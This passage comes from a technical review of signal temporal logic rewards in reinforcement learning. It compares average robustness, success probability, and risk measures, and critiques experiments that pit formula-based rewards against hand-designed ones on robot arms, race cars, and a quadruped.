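The proof looks at the state in which a run comes closest to satisfying ψ or, if it succeeds, gets deepest inside. The probability that this state satisfies ψ is p. Jones and colleagues treat the score of this state as the score of the run, which splits the average into a part for successful runs and a part for failed ones:

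J = p · m₊ + (1 − p) · m₋

The published derivation has the wrong sign in the part for failed runs, but the next step holds with or without this error. Differentiating the average robustness with respect to the probability of success p gives m₊ − m₋, which is positive because successes score above zero and failures below. The paper concludes from this that any policy change that raises the average also raises the probability of success.

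The conclusion doesn't follow, because the derivative treats m₊ and m₋ as constants. Switching from policy A to policy B lowers p from 0.99 to 0.5, but it also raises m₊ from 0.1 to 2, and the average goes up.

The three stated assumptions don't rule this out. If we divide the two-goal robot's floor into cells that each lie wholly inside or wholly outside a goal, and the score rises with every cell nearer to a goal or deeper inside one, then all three assumptions hold and B still has the higher average. The example violates a fourth, unstated assumption, that the average score among successes is the same for every policy, and so is the average score among failures.

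A weaker sufficient condition is that one policy has the highest probability of scoring above x for every value of x. That policy then maximizes both the average robustness and the probability of success. The condition is plausible for a robot with one goal and one sensible route, where moving towards the centre of the goal region raises the score and makes the robot less likely to slip out. It fails when a riskier route leads to a higher score.

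### Learning under each objective

Jones and colleagues also trained agents on both objectives. After each episode, the agent worked backwards through the steps, giving each one the larger of its own score and the discounted value of the next step. This avoids turning the maximum into a sum. Apart from discounting, the rule in their convergence proof gives the exact probability, but it can underestimate average robustness. Suppose the robot has already scored 0.3, and two steps later it has an even chance of scoring 0.4 or −1. It keeps the 0.3 if it then scores −1, so its expected final score is 0.35. The rule takes the larger of 0.3 and the average of the two later scores, −0.3, so it returns 0.3.

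In the first test, a robot on a grid had to enter a coloured region within 20 time units and then stay out of such regions for a few steps. After 300 training episodes, the agent trained on robustness and the one trained on probability both succeeded in all 500 trial runs. Their average scores were 0.26 and 0.23 respectively, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs.

The second test required the robot to visit a blue and a green region in every window of four time units. After 1,200 episodes, the agent trained on robustness always succeeded and the agent trained on probability never did. Jones and colleagues note that with unlimited training, the agent trained on probability would do at least as well as the other. It failed because it received no reward for near misses, so it had to search at random until it happened to satisfy the formula.

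In the two grid tasks described earlier, Aksaray and colleagues compared the same objectives using standard Q-learning and their exponential rewards. With a robot that moved as intended 93 percent of the time, they got these results:

| Task | Trained on | Satisfaction rate | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a corner region | Probability | 99.9% | 0.523 |
| Reach a corner region | Robustness | 100% | 1.497 |
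| Patrol between two regions | Probability | 73.2% | 0.084 |
| Patrol between two regions | Robustness | 93.6% | 0.422 |

On the reaching task, training on robustness nearly tripled the average score, which is the benefit one would expect from average robustness when success is easy.

The patrol result needs a different explanation. The agent trained on probability was 20 percentage points below a success rate that the same robot could achieve, so it can't have found the policy most likely to succeed. One reason is that the learning rate, the weight given to each new experience, shrank by 5 percent per episode and was below 0.0005 after 150 of the 2,000 episodes. The convergence theorem that Aksaray and colleagues cite requires learning rates whose sum grows without limit, but theirs add up to only 19. The experiment therefore mostly shows which reward lets the agent learn faster.

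The reward also doesn't quite represent the probability of success. For "always φ", it is close to 0 when φ holds and −1 when it doesn't, so the agent minimizes the average number of violations. The patrol formula covers 13 windows. A policy that violates one window in every run averages 1 violation per run, and a policy that violates all 13 in a tenth of its runs averages 1.3. The reward therefore favors the first policy, which never satisfies the formula, over the second, which satisfies it in 90 percent of runs. For "eventually", the same kind of reward counts how many steps the robot spends at its goal.

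### The attitude to risk in an exponential reward

As shown earlier, the robustness version of these rewards doesn't maximize the average when chance is involved. For "eventually", if one step dominates each run, the objective is equivalent to

(1/β) · log E[e^{βρ}]

This is the guaranteed score that the agent values as much as the gamble. At β = 50, the value Aksaray and colleagues used, it is 0.100 for policy A and 1.986 for policy B. Failing half the time lowers B's score by only 0.014.

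For "always", the equivalent score is −(1/β) · log E[e^{−βρ}]. If the scores of A and B came from an "always" requirement, A would get −0.008 and B −0.986, because rare failures almost entirely determine the result. At small β, the equivalent score is close to the average plus β/2 times the variance of the scores for "eventually", and the average minus the same term for "always". The agent is therefore risk-seeking for "eventually" and risk-averse for "always", and a larger β strengthens both tendencies. For "always", a β of 0.5 is enough to make the agent prefer A to B.

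An engineer who chooses β to approximate a maximum closely therefore also chooses an extreme attitude to risk, and the formula's outer operator determines whether it is cautious or risk-seeking. The patrol task has an outer "always", so the successful agent was trained on a cautious reward. Aksaray and colleagues didn't train an agent on the plain average, so their results can't show how well that would have worked.

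### Requiring a margin

Several objectives lie between the average and the probability. They rank the two policies as follows:

| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.098 | 0.5 | B |
| Probability of a score of at least 0 | 99% | 50% | A |
| Probability of a score of at least 0.05 | 99% | 50% | A |
| Probability of a score of at least 0.5 | 0% | 50% | B |
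| Average score of the worst 5% of runs | 0.06 | −1 | A |

A simple alternative to average robustness is the probability that the robustness score reaches a required margin. It doesn't reward margin beyond the requirement, so a few excellent runs can't make up for frequent failures. The engineer has to know what margin the robot needs, and if that margin is out of reach, the objective is flat at zero.

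Wang and colleagues apply this idea to delays. One of their agents maximizes the probability that the time robustness is at least δ steps. The other maximizes the average spatial score under the worst delay of up to δ steps. A warehouse robot on a grid had to reach a storage area and stay there briefly, or patrol between two loading stations. After 10,000 training episodes, 1,000 test runs gave these results:

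| Task | Objective | Satisfied | Satisfied even if δ steps late | Average spatial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, δ = 2 | Probability | 96.7% | 96.3% | 0.994 |
| Reach, δ = 2 | Average | 95.7% | 95.0% | 1.274 |
| Patrol, δ = 1 | Probability | 64.8% | 55.0% | 0.043 |
| Patrol, δ = 1 | Average | 65.7% | 56.8% | 0.079 |

The differences in success are small enough to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues attribute the similarity to the exponential rewards, which at β = 50 are nearly the same for both agents. The main difference is that the second agent went to the centre of the storage area.

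The patrol resembles the one in which Aksaray and colleagues found a gap of 20 points, but the gap disappeared when Wang and colleagues trained for five times as many episodes and let the learning rate fall much more slowly. The tasks differ in their details, so this is only indirect evidence that slow learning caused the earlier gap.

### Measuring the worst runs

Finance has standard measures for rare, large losses, and Lindemann and colleagues apply them to STL by treating −ρ as the loss. The value at risk at level 95 percent is the smallest number that the loss does not exceed with at least 95 percent probability. It is −0.1 for policy A and 1 for policy B. A value at risk of −m or lower means that the probability of reaching a margin of at least m is at least 95 percent.

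The value at risk does not depend on how bad the remaining runs are. If A's rare failures scored −10 instead of −0.1, its value at risk would still be −0.1. The conditional value at risk would change, because it includes the size of those failures. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) defines it, for continuous distributions, as the average loss in the cases where the loss is at least the value at risk. At level 95 percent, this is the average over the worst 5 percent of runs. Policy A's worst 5 percent have an average score of 0.06, but if its failures scored −10, that average would be −1.92.

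Lindemann and colleagues show that risk computed from the classical score ρ is never lower than risk computed from the true tolerance, because ρ is never greater than a successful run's true tolerance. This holds for every risk measure that never falls when losses rise.

Most of this work evaluates finished controllers. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) estimates the risk of four neural networks that keep a car in its lane in the driving simulator CARLA. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) computes upper bounds on both measures from a limited number of runs. For the conditional value at risk, it assumes that the scores are bounded, because otherwise a single extremely bad run missing from the sample could change the answer by any amount. The same problem would affect training, since an agent that maximizes the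 average of its worst 5 percent of runs learns from only one run in twenty.

### Chance inside the formula

The engineer can also apply probability to each predicate instead of the final score. Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems*, count a predicate as true only if it holds with probability at least 1 − η for every distribution that has the known mean and covariance. For a linear margin, this means that the average margin must be at least

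√((1 − η)/η)

times its standard deviation. At η = 0.05 the factor is 4.36. In effect, obstacles grow and goals shrink as the robot's position becomes less certain. The controller needs a linear model of the robot, and the limit applies at each moment, not to the whole run. If the robot had an independent 5 percent chance of a collision at each of 100 steps, it would almost certainly collide at some point.

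Yoo and Belta (2015), in *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, combine probabilities throughout the formula. Their drone searches for targets whose positions it knows only as probability distributions. They argue that probability suits such estimates better than robustness, and that the average of nested minimums and maximums is hard to calculate. For "always", they multiply the probabilities of all steps. For "eventually", they multiply the probabilities of failure and subtract the product from 1, so chances of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 of finding a target combine to 0.988.

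These rules treat the steps as independent, but if the drone is searching the wrong valley, all four attempts fail together, so the true probability is lower. Estimating the probability from complete simulated runs avoids this error.

The graded automaton rewards of Bozkurt and colleagues, which reach full credit one unit inside a region, amount to assuming random noise on each predicate. This reduces the conflict between the objectives but does not always remove it. If the two-goal robot visits its goal for a single step, policy A gets a tenth of the credit in 99 percent of runs and policy B gets full credit in half of them, so B still earns more on average. A longer stay would help A because credit accumulates, and so would giving full credit at a depth of 0.1. The engineer should therefore match the assumed noise to the real disturbance.

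### Success as a constraint

The engineer can instead set a minimum probability of success and maximize another quantity. Bartocci and colleagues did this for their chemical system, maximizing average robustness with a penalty whenever the probability fell below 0.75. After about 3,400 simulated runs, the search found a reaction rate with a probability of 1 and an average robustness of 349. The constraint had little effect there, because maximizing the average and maximizing the probability led to the same rate.

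In the two-goal example, a constraint does change the result. A common way to enforce one is to add the probability to the objective, multiplied by a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

E[ρ] + λ · P(ρ ≥ 0)

Training raises λ when the policy succeeds too rarely and lowers it when the success rate exceeds the minimum. Policy A scores higher than B once λ exceeds 0.82. The second term is the average of a bonus of λ for each successful run, so the constraint acts as a success bonus that training adjusts. It also lets the agent fail in some runs to raise its average robustness. If the minimum success rate is 95 percent, the agent gets the highest average robustness by randomly choosing B in about 8 percent of runs and A in the rest.

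Ikemoto and Ushio use a multiplier to save fuel or other control effort while satisfying an STL formula. Early in training, an agent that considers both goals may learn only to save effort, for example by hardly moving, so it seldom satisfies the formula. They therefore train the agent in two phases. It first learns to satisfy the formula without regard to effort, and the second phase adds the effort term and the multiplier.

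The reward for the formula is the probability version of the exponential reward, which counts violations or successes instead of measuring the probability. For "always", constraining the average count gives a guarantee, because the probability of at least one violation can't exceed the average number of violations. If the average is below 0.05 per run, at least 95 percent of runs satisfy the formula. Discounting weakens this guarantee for violations late in a run. For "eventually", there is no such guarantee. A robot that spends 20 steps at its goal in half of its runs averages 10 successful steps, while a robot that spends one step there in every run averages only 1, even though it always succeeds.

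## Results against hand-designed rewards in robots and driving

Many papers report that a new logic-derived reward works better than older ones, but the older ones often come from formulas too. Singh and Saha compared five versions of the robustness score, Meng and colleagues removed terms from their own reward, and Bozkurt and colleagues tested an automaton reward against online robustness. These comparisons help an engineer who has already decided to write a formula. Testing whether a formula works better than a hand-written reward requires training agents on both for the same task and grading them by the same measure.

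### A simulated arm

Li, Vasile and Belta used temporal logic scores as rewards in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, a 2017 robotics conference paper. Their language, truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), has the same minimum-and-maximum score as STL but doesn't require a time limit on every operator. They argue that compulsory limits cause trouble in robotics. For example, a robot putting a beer in the fridge only needs to work at an acceptable speed, and a deadline that its motors can't meet would make the task impossible.

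In the first task, a simulated arm with three joints had to bring its hand to a goal and keep it there while avoiding two obstacles:

F G(distance to goal < 0.2) ∧ G(outside both obstacles)

They wrote two competing rewards by hand. One paid 5 for each step at the goal, −2 for each step inside an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The other paid, at every step,

−c₁ · (distance to the goal) + c₂ · (sum of the distances to the obstacles)

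They searched a grid of values for c₁ and c₂ and reported the best result.

All agents learned by relative entropy policy search (REPS), which runs a batch of episodes, gives high-scoring ones more weight in the next policy, and limits how much each update can change the policy. REPS can work with one score per episode, which is what robustness provides. The policy had separate parameters for each time step, so it could follow a schedule without memory. Each reward was used in four training runs of 4,000 episodes. The agents with hand-designed rewards were also trained with a second version of REPS, which credits an action only with the rewards that follow it, but this helped only a little.

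On this task, the tuned distance reward did about as well as the formula. The second task required the hand to visit three goals once each, in a fixed order, while avoiding three obstacles. After 10,000 episodes per run, the formula was well ahead, and the agent trained with fixed-value rewards had learned nothing useful.

The distance reward for the second task has a flaw that may explain much of the gap. It penalizes distance from the next goal and rewards distance from the other two. Suppose the goals are 2 units apart, and the weights are 1 for the next goal and 0.5 for each of the others. Ignoring the obstacles, a hand that waits just outside the first goal receives about −0.2 + 0.5 × (2 + 2) = 1.8 per step. When it enters, the second goal becomes the next one, and the reward drops to about −2 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 2) = −0.9. The hand can get back to 1.8 only by travelling to the edge of the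 second goal, so it receives more by never entering the first. No positive weights remove this drop, so the grid search couldn't fix it. A reward for progress towards the next goal, with a bonus on arrival, would have been a stronger baseline.

Li, Vasile and Belta graded all agents by their average robustness, since returns on different scales can't be compared. This favours the agents trained on robustness. It also gives no credit for reaching the goal early, whereas the distance reward is higher for early arrival. In a finite recording, the robustness of "eventually always at the goal" depends only on the last step, because every stretch that runs to the end includes that step and so can't score higher than the last step does by itself. An arm that arrives at step 20 and stays therefore scores the same as one that arrives at step 200. Satisfaction rates would have shown whether the lower-scoring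 agents failed the task or completed it with less margin.

### Toast on a real robot

The same study includes a hardware test. A Baxter, an industrial robot arm with a gripper, had to put a slice of bread into a toaster and learn when to let go. The formula required the arm never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot eventually, and to keep the gripper closed until then and open afterwards. Training took 800 episodes of about six seconds each.

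The hand-designed reward penalized distance from the slot, closeness to the toaster and the wrong gripper position. Li, Vasile and Belta tuned its three weights by hand because an exhaustive search on a physical robot would have taken too long. They then ran each final policy ten times. The policy trained on the formula succeeded every time, while the policy trained on the hand-designed reward failed because it had not learned when to open the gripper.

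This reward also drops when the robot makes progress. A closed gripper brings no penalty until the hand first comes within 3 cm of the slot. After that, the reward penalizes a closed gripper by 100 times its weight until the gripper opens. A robot that hovers 4 cm away avoids the penalty. This could explain the failure in the trials, but so could bad luck in training, since the ten trials for each reward repeat a single policy.

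Li, Vasile and Belta attribute the success to taking the minimum over the requirements, which focuses learning on whichever one is currently limiting the score and leaves no weights to balance. Earlier sections called this property shadowing. It probably does less harm when a task has few requirements and the agent can improve the worst one directly.

### Agents trained only on formulas

In their 2020 study, Kapoor and colleagues used the environments' own rewards only for evaluation and trained no agent on a hand-designed reward. They first trained a neural network on trajectories generated with random actions to predict the robot's motion. At every step, an optimizer then searched for the action sequence with the highest predicted robustness, and the robot carried out the first action.

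Two of the five tasks involved driving. In the first, a car had to follow another that sped up and braked erratically:

F G(15 < gap < 50)

The score averaged 7.7 over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 5.5. The best possible score is 17.5, reached at a gap of 32.5. Because the formula again depends only on the last step, it doesn't rule out a dangerously small gap earlier in the run. The second task was parking, where the car had to come within 0.02 units of a spot in both directions. The margin averaged 0.017, close to perfect, but the formula doesn't constrain the car's heading or require it to stop, so a car that drove straight across the spot would pass.

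These results show that a planner can optimize robustness with a learned model, but not whether it would have done worse with a conventional reward. *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (Curry and Speranzon, 2026) studies the geometry of an agent's internal representations and doesn't compare rewards either. Curry and Speranzon trained the agent on the robustness of a complete 195-step game. In one game, for example, it had to be on a green square at some point between steps 92 and 165. The agent learned to play well, helped by an on-screen marker that showed when the time window was open.

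### Five tasks and six rewards

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021) ran a much broader comparison in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*. In two of their tasks, a simulated car had to complete a lap without hitting the walls or follow another car. The others used a lunar lander with an obstacle near its landing pad and a two-legged walker on flat or rough ground. They trained every agent with soft actor-critic, using ten seeds, and tested each policy in 50 episodes.

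Their method, HPRS, sorts requirements into three classes. Safety comes first, then a single target, then comfort, such as smooth steering. The table gives the percentage of test episodes that met both the safety requirements and the target:

| Task | Hand-designed reward | TLTL robustness at the end | Sliding windows | Weighted sum of requirements | HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lap | 74 | 32 | 0 | 75 | 73 |
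| Following a car | 97 | 12 | 0 | 81 | 99 |
| Lander | 72 | 0 | 49 | 91 | 91 |
| Walker, flat | 99 | 45 | 0 | 43 | 96 |
| Walker, rough | 29 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 85 |

(The weighted sum gives safety the most weight and comfort the least. With equal weights the results are similar.)

HPRS roughly matched the hand-designed reward on three tasks and clearly beat it on two. On rough ground, the agent with the hand-designed reward stayed safe in 84 percent of episodes but seldom reached the end of the course. Berducci and colleagues think HPRS gives a more effective signal within the same amount of training, so longer training might narrow the gap. The lander comparison is harder to interpret because they added the obstacle to the standard task, and the reward that experts wrote for the original task may not have suited the new one.

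Robustness itself performed poorly as a reward. TLTL, which had beaten hand-designed rewards on the robot arm, trailed them on all five tasks. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's sliding windows also trailed them, although their drone had learned faster with sliding windows than with a hand-designed reward. On the lander and on rough ground, the TLTL agents were safe in more than 90 percent of episodes but never reached the target, much like the motionless robots in the previous sections. Berducci and colleagues attribute this to shadowing within the single formula.

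The learning algorithm probably matters as well. REPS needs only one score per episode, but soft actor-critic learns from individual steps, which makes credit assignment hard when the only reward comes at the end. Its policy also lacks the time-dependent settings that let the robot arm follow a schedule. In every one of these studies, the reward that the researchers had designed themselves ranked at or near the top, but they also knew best how to set it up and had the most reason to keep adjusting it.

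### What HPRS rewards

HPRS derives its reward from formal requirements but doesn't use the robustness of a trajectory. It gives each state a potential and pays the change in potential at every step, plus 1 for reaching the target. A safety requirement scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Any other requirement scores 1 if it holds and falls towards 0 as the violation grows. For a lap with one safety requirement S, lap progress T and five comfort requirements C₁ to C₅, the potential is

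Ψ = S + S·T + S·T·(C₁ + … + C₅)

Halfway round the track, a car that meets every comfort requirement has a potential of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 4. If it hits a wall, S becomes 0 and the potential drops to 0. Comfort counts for little at the start of the lap and more as the car makes progress. Clipping the scores prevents a large margin on one requirement from making up for a failure on another. Because the progress and comfort terms are multiplied by S, they can't offset a crash, as they could in a weighted sum.

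Berducci and colleagues prove that this shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if future rewards aren't discounted. Setting aside the problem of the final potential, described earlier, comfort should then make no difference to the best policy. In their experiments it made a large difference. With the comfort requirements, the car stayed below its maximum speed 99 percent of the time instead of 36 percent, and its controls were smooth 70 percent of the time instead of 32 percent. (It also kept above its minimum speed less often, 48 percent of the time instead of 89 percent.)

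Discounting explains how this is possible. Berducci and colleagues pay Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), without the factor γ, but train with γ = 0.99. Over T steps these payments add up to

γᵀ⁻¹Ψ_T − Ψ₀ + (1 − γ)(Ψ₁ + γΨ₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²Ψ_{T−1})

The last part rewards the car with 1 percent of its potential at every step, so comfort along the way raises the return. Keeping the potential one unit higher from step 1 to the end adds exactly 1 to the return, while the discounted reward for finishing a 200-step lap is only 0.99¹⁹⁹, or about 0.14. The agents therefore trained mostly on a weighted average of how well they met the requirements, and the proof doesn't cover that objective. It may well be a better objective for driving, but if so, the good results are evidence for the way HPRS combines requirements rather than for shaping that leaves the task unchanged.

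### Race cars on a real track

Berducci and colleagues also ran their driving policies on F1TENTH cars, which are model race cars with a laser scanner and an onboard computer. The policy chose a speed and a steering angle ten times per second. They varied the car's mass, sensor noise and motor response during simulated training to prepare the policy for the real car. The real car drove smoothly along the track, and in a second demonstration it followed another car at a comfortable distance.

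The tests on a real car are stronger evidence than simulation that the policies work, since jerky steering that works in simulation can fail on a real motor. But the researchers report demonstrations instead of success rates, and they didn't test a policy trained on the hand-designed reward on the same car. That policy completed the lap about as often in simulation, so it might have worked on the car too. The toaster experiment is the clearer hardware comparison, although it has only one policy per reward.

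### A walking robot with several gaits

In *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) tried STL on a simulated Barkour, a four-legged robot from Google. The robot had to follow speed commands and change its gait as it sped up: a walking trot below 0.7 m/s, a trot (diagonal legs move together) up to 1.7 m/s, and a bound (the front legs land together, then the hind legs) above that.

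The formulas set limits on torque, tilt and body height, on the error in speed, and on the pattern of foot contacts. For a bound, for example, the robot must spend at least a certain share of the last 30 steps with all four feet off the ground. The reward adds three parts:

r = w₁ tanh(safety) + w₂ tanh(tracking) + w₃ tanh(gait) − effort

Each word in brackets stands for a smoothed minimum over the requirements in that group, and the weights lie between 1.0 and 1.3. Because the groups are added, good tracking and a good gait can outweigh poor safety. The result is partly a conventional weighted reward whose terms are computed from logic formulas.

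In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues then had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6, write the formulas. They compared the results with the hand-engineered reward from the original Barkour paper and with Text2Reward, a method in which a language model writes the reward directly as program code. All agents trained with PPO in the same environment. The test was 20 runs at each of nine speeds from 0.3 to 2.1 m/s, and a run succeeded if the average speed was within 15 percent of the command:

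| Reward | No gait prescribed | Three gaits prescribed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered Barkour reward | fails at 2.0 and 2.1 m/s | – |
| STL written by people | – | succeeds at every speed |
| STL written by GPT-5.5 | succeeds at every speed | fails from 1.9 m/s |
| STL written by Qwen 3.6 | fails from 1.6 m/s | succeeds at every speed |
| Code written by GPT-5.5 (Text2Reward) | succeeds at every speed | fails from 1.9 m/s |

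The hand-engineered reward failed only at the two highest test speeds, both above the training maximum of 1.9 m/s. Following slightly faster commands is a useful but narrow advantage, and the code from Text2Reward had it as well. The choice of language model and of gaits affected the results more than the choice between formulas and code.

When the task prescribed gaits, the STL rewards had an advantage. The robot trained on human-written formulas matched the intended gaits most consistently, and the one trained on Qwen's formulas produced the correct bounding gait at high speed but missed several of the slower gaits. The original Barkour reward gives a designer little control over the order in which the feet land, so comparing it with the STL rewards on gait tests whether the designer specified the gait at all. Text2Reward is a better comparison because its prompt could describe the same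 gaits. Its robot fell in every run at 1.9 m/s and above.

When no gait was prescribed, the robots trained on GPT-5.5's formulas and those trained on its code both scored 100 percent but moved badly. They used a bound-like gait at every speed, moving their legs rapidly and bouncing up and down even at 0.3 m/s. Atasever and colleagues found this by watching the robots. The problem occurred with both the logic-based reward and the coded one because neither ruled out the bouncing.

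### Where the tuning goes

An engineer who writes the reward as a formula doesn't have to balance weights, but still has to choose thresholds, scales and smoothing constants. In the toaster task, Li, Vasile and Belta rescaled the gripper margin by hand to make it comparable with the distances. They also tuned the competing reward by hand.

For the walking robot, Atasever and colleagues recorded 50 expert runs for each speed range and set every threshold from the spread of the values, for example at a high percentile of the experts' speed error. The experts were three controllers that the group had trained using a revised version of an existing reward and a schedule of increasing speeds. The thresholds therefore depended on first getting the robot to walk, trot and bound with hand-designed rewards. In the follow-up, the group also chose the length of the scoring window for each language model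 from five candidates, based on how well the trained robots did.

This preparation still gives one controller for all three gaits and lets an engineer see which limit a bad run violated. It also lets the group screen formulas from a language model by discarding any that the experts violate more than half the time. But the comparison doesn't show that formulas can replace hand-designed rewards, because the formulas depended on those rewards. A fairer comparison would have used a hand-designed reward tuned on the same expert runs.

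In *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*, Zhao and Campos (2021) automated most of the tuning that users would otherwise do. Their system, part of Microsoft's Bonsai platform for industrial control, lets a user write goals such as "drive the tank level into this range" or "avoid this temperature". A program translates the goals into a temporal logic, builds an automaton and gives the agent robustness as its reward at every step. The system extends a method for robot manipulation that Li, Serlin, Yang and Belta published in *Science Robotics* in 2019. According to Zhao and Campos, the older method ended an episode once the robot completed its task, whereas theirs can continue the episode so that the agent keeps improving.

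Plain robustness wasn't enough to make this work on practical problems. Zhao and Campos added four adjustments:

- They divide each margin by the range of its variable, which they estimate by sampling.
- They make the reward twice as steep inside the target region as outside.
- They limit the reward to between −2 and 2 per step, because 2 worked best on most problems.
- If an episode ends early, they pay 2 for every remaining step after a success and −2 after a failure.

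The last adjustment addresses the incentive to quit early that many robustness rewards create, as described in earlier sections. An agent that fails at step 10 of 100 loses another 180 points, 2 for each of the 90 remaining steps. It can't lose more than 2 points on any step, so continuing could not have given it a lower score.

With these settings, the system learned to hold a ball within 5 mm of the centre of a tilting plate and to fill a tank to any level without overflowing it. In a chemical reactor, it brought the concentration within 0.08 of its target, when the goal was to get within 0.25. The results show that one set of adjustments can serve several tasks. They don't show that it beats an expert's reward, because Zhao and Campos didn't train agents on hand-designed rewards.

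Their measure also overstates success. For staying in a range, the "goal satisfaction rate" is 100 percent minus the share of steps outside the range multiplied by the distance from it, measured as a fraction of a reference distance. A system that never enters the range but stays within a tenth of the reference distance from it still scores at least 90 percent. Their stricter definition of success for a whole episode would have been the better measure to plot.

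### A fairer trial

A fair comparison would give two designers the same list of requirements before either writes anything. One would turn the list into a temporal logic formula and the other into a conventional reward, and each would get the same number of training runs for tuning. Choosing a threshold, window length, smoothing constant or weight would all count as tuning. The designer of the conventional reward should want it to win, and should reward progress in such a way that reaching a goal never lowers the reward.

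The satisfaction rates and lowest margins recommended earlier for each requirement would be a fairer way to compare the two rewards than average robustness, which favours the formula. People should also watch some of the runs, because the bouncing robot passed every numerical test of success.

For a fair comparison, both agents need the same information, including any flags for completed stages, and an algorithm that suits their reward. Using only soft actor-critic puts a reward given at the end of an episode at a disadvantage, while using only whole-episode search ignores the step-by-step feedback of a hand-designed reward. Testing each reward with both kinds of algorithm would separate the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm.

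Each reward also needs enough training runs. If two rewards were equally good, all four runs with the first would beat all four with the second in about one of every 70 such comparisons, so four seeds per reward can reveal only a large and consistent difference. Finally, the designers should record their working hours, because a formula that only matches a hand-designed reward would still be worth using if it took an afternoon to write instead of two weeks.
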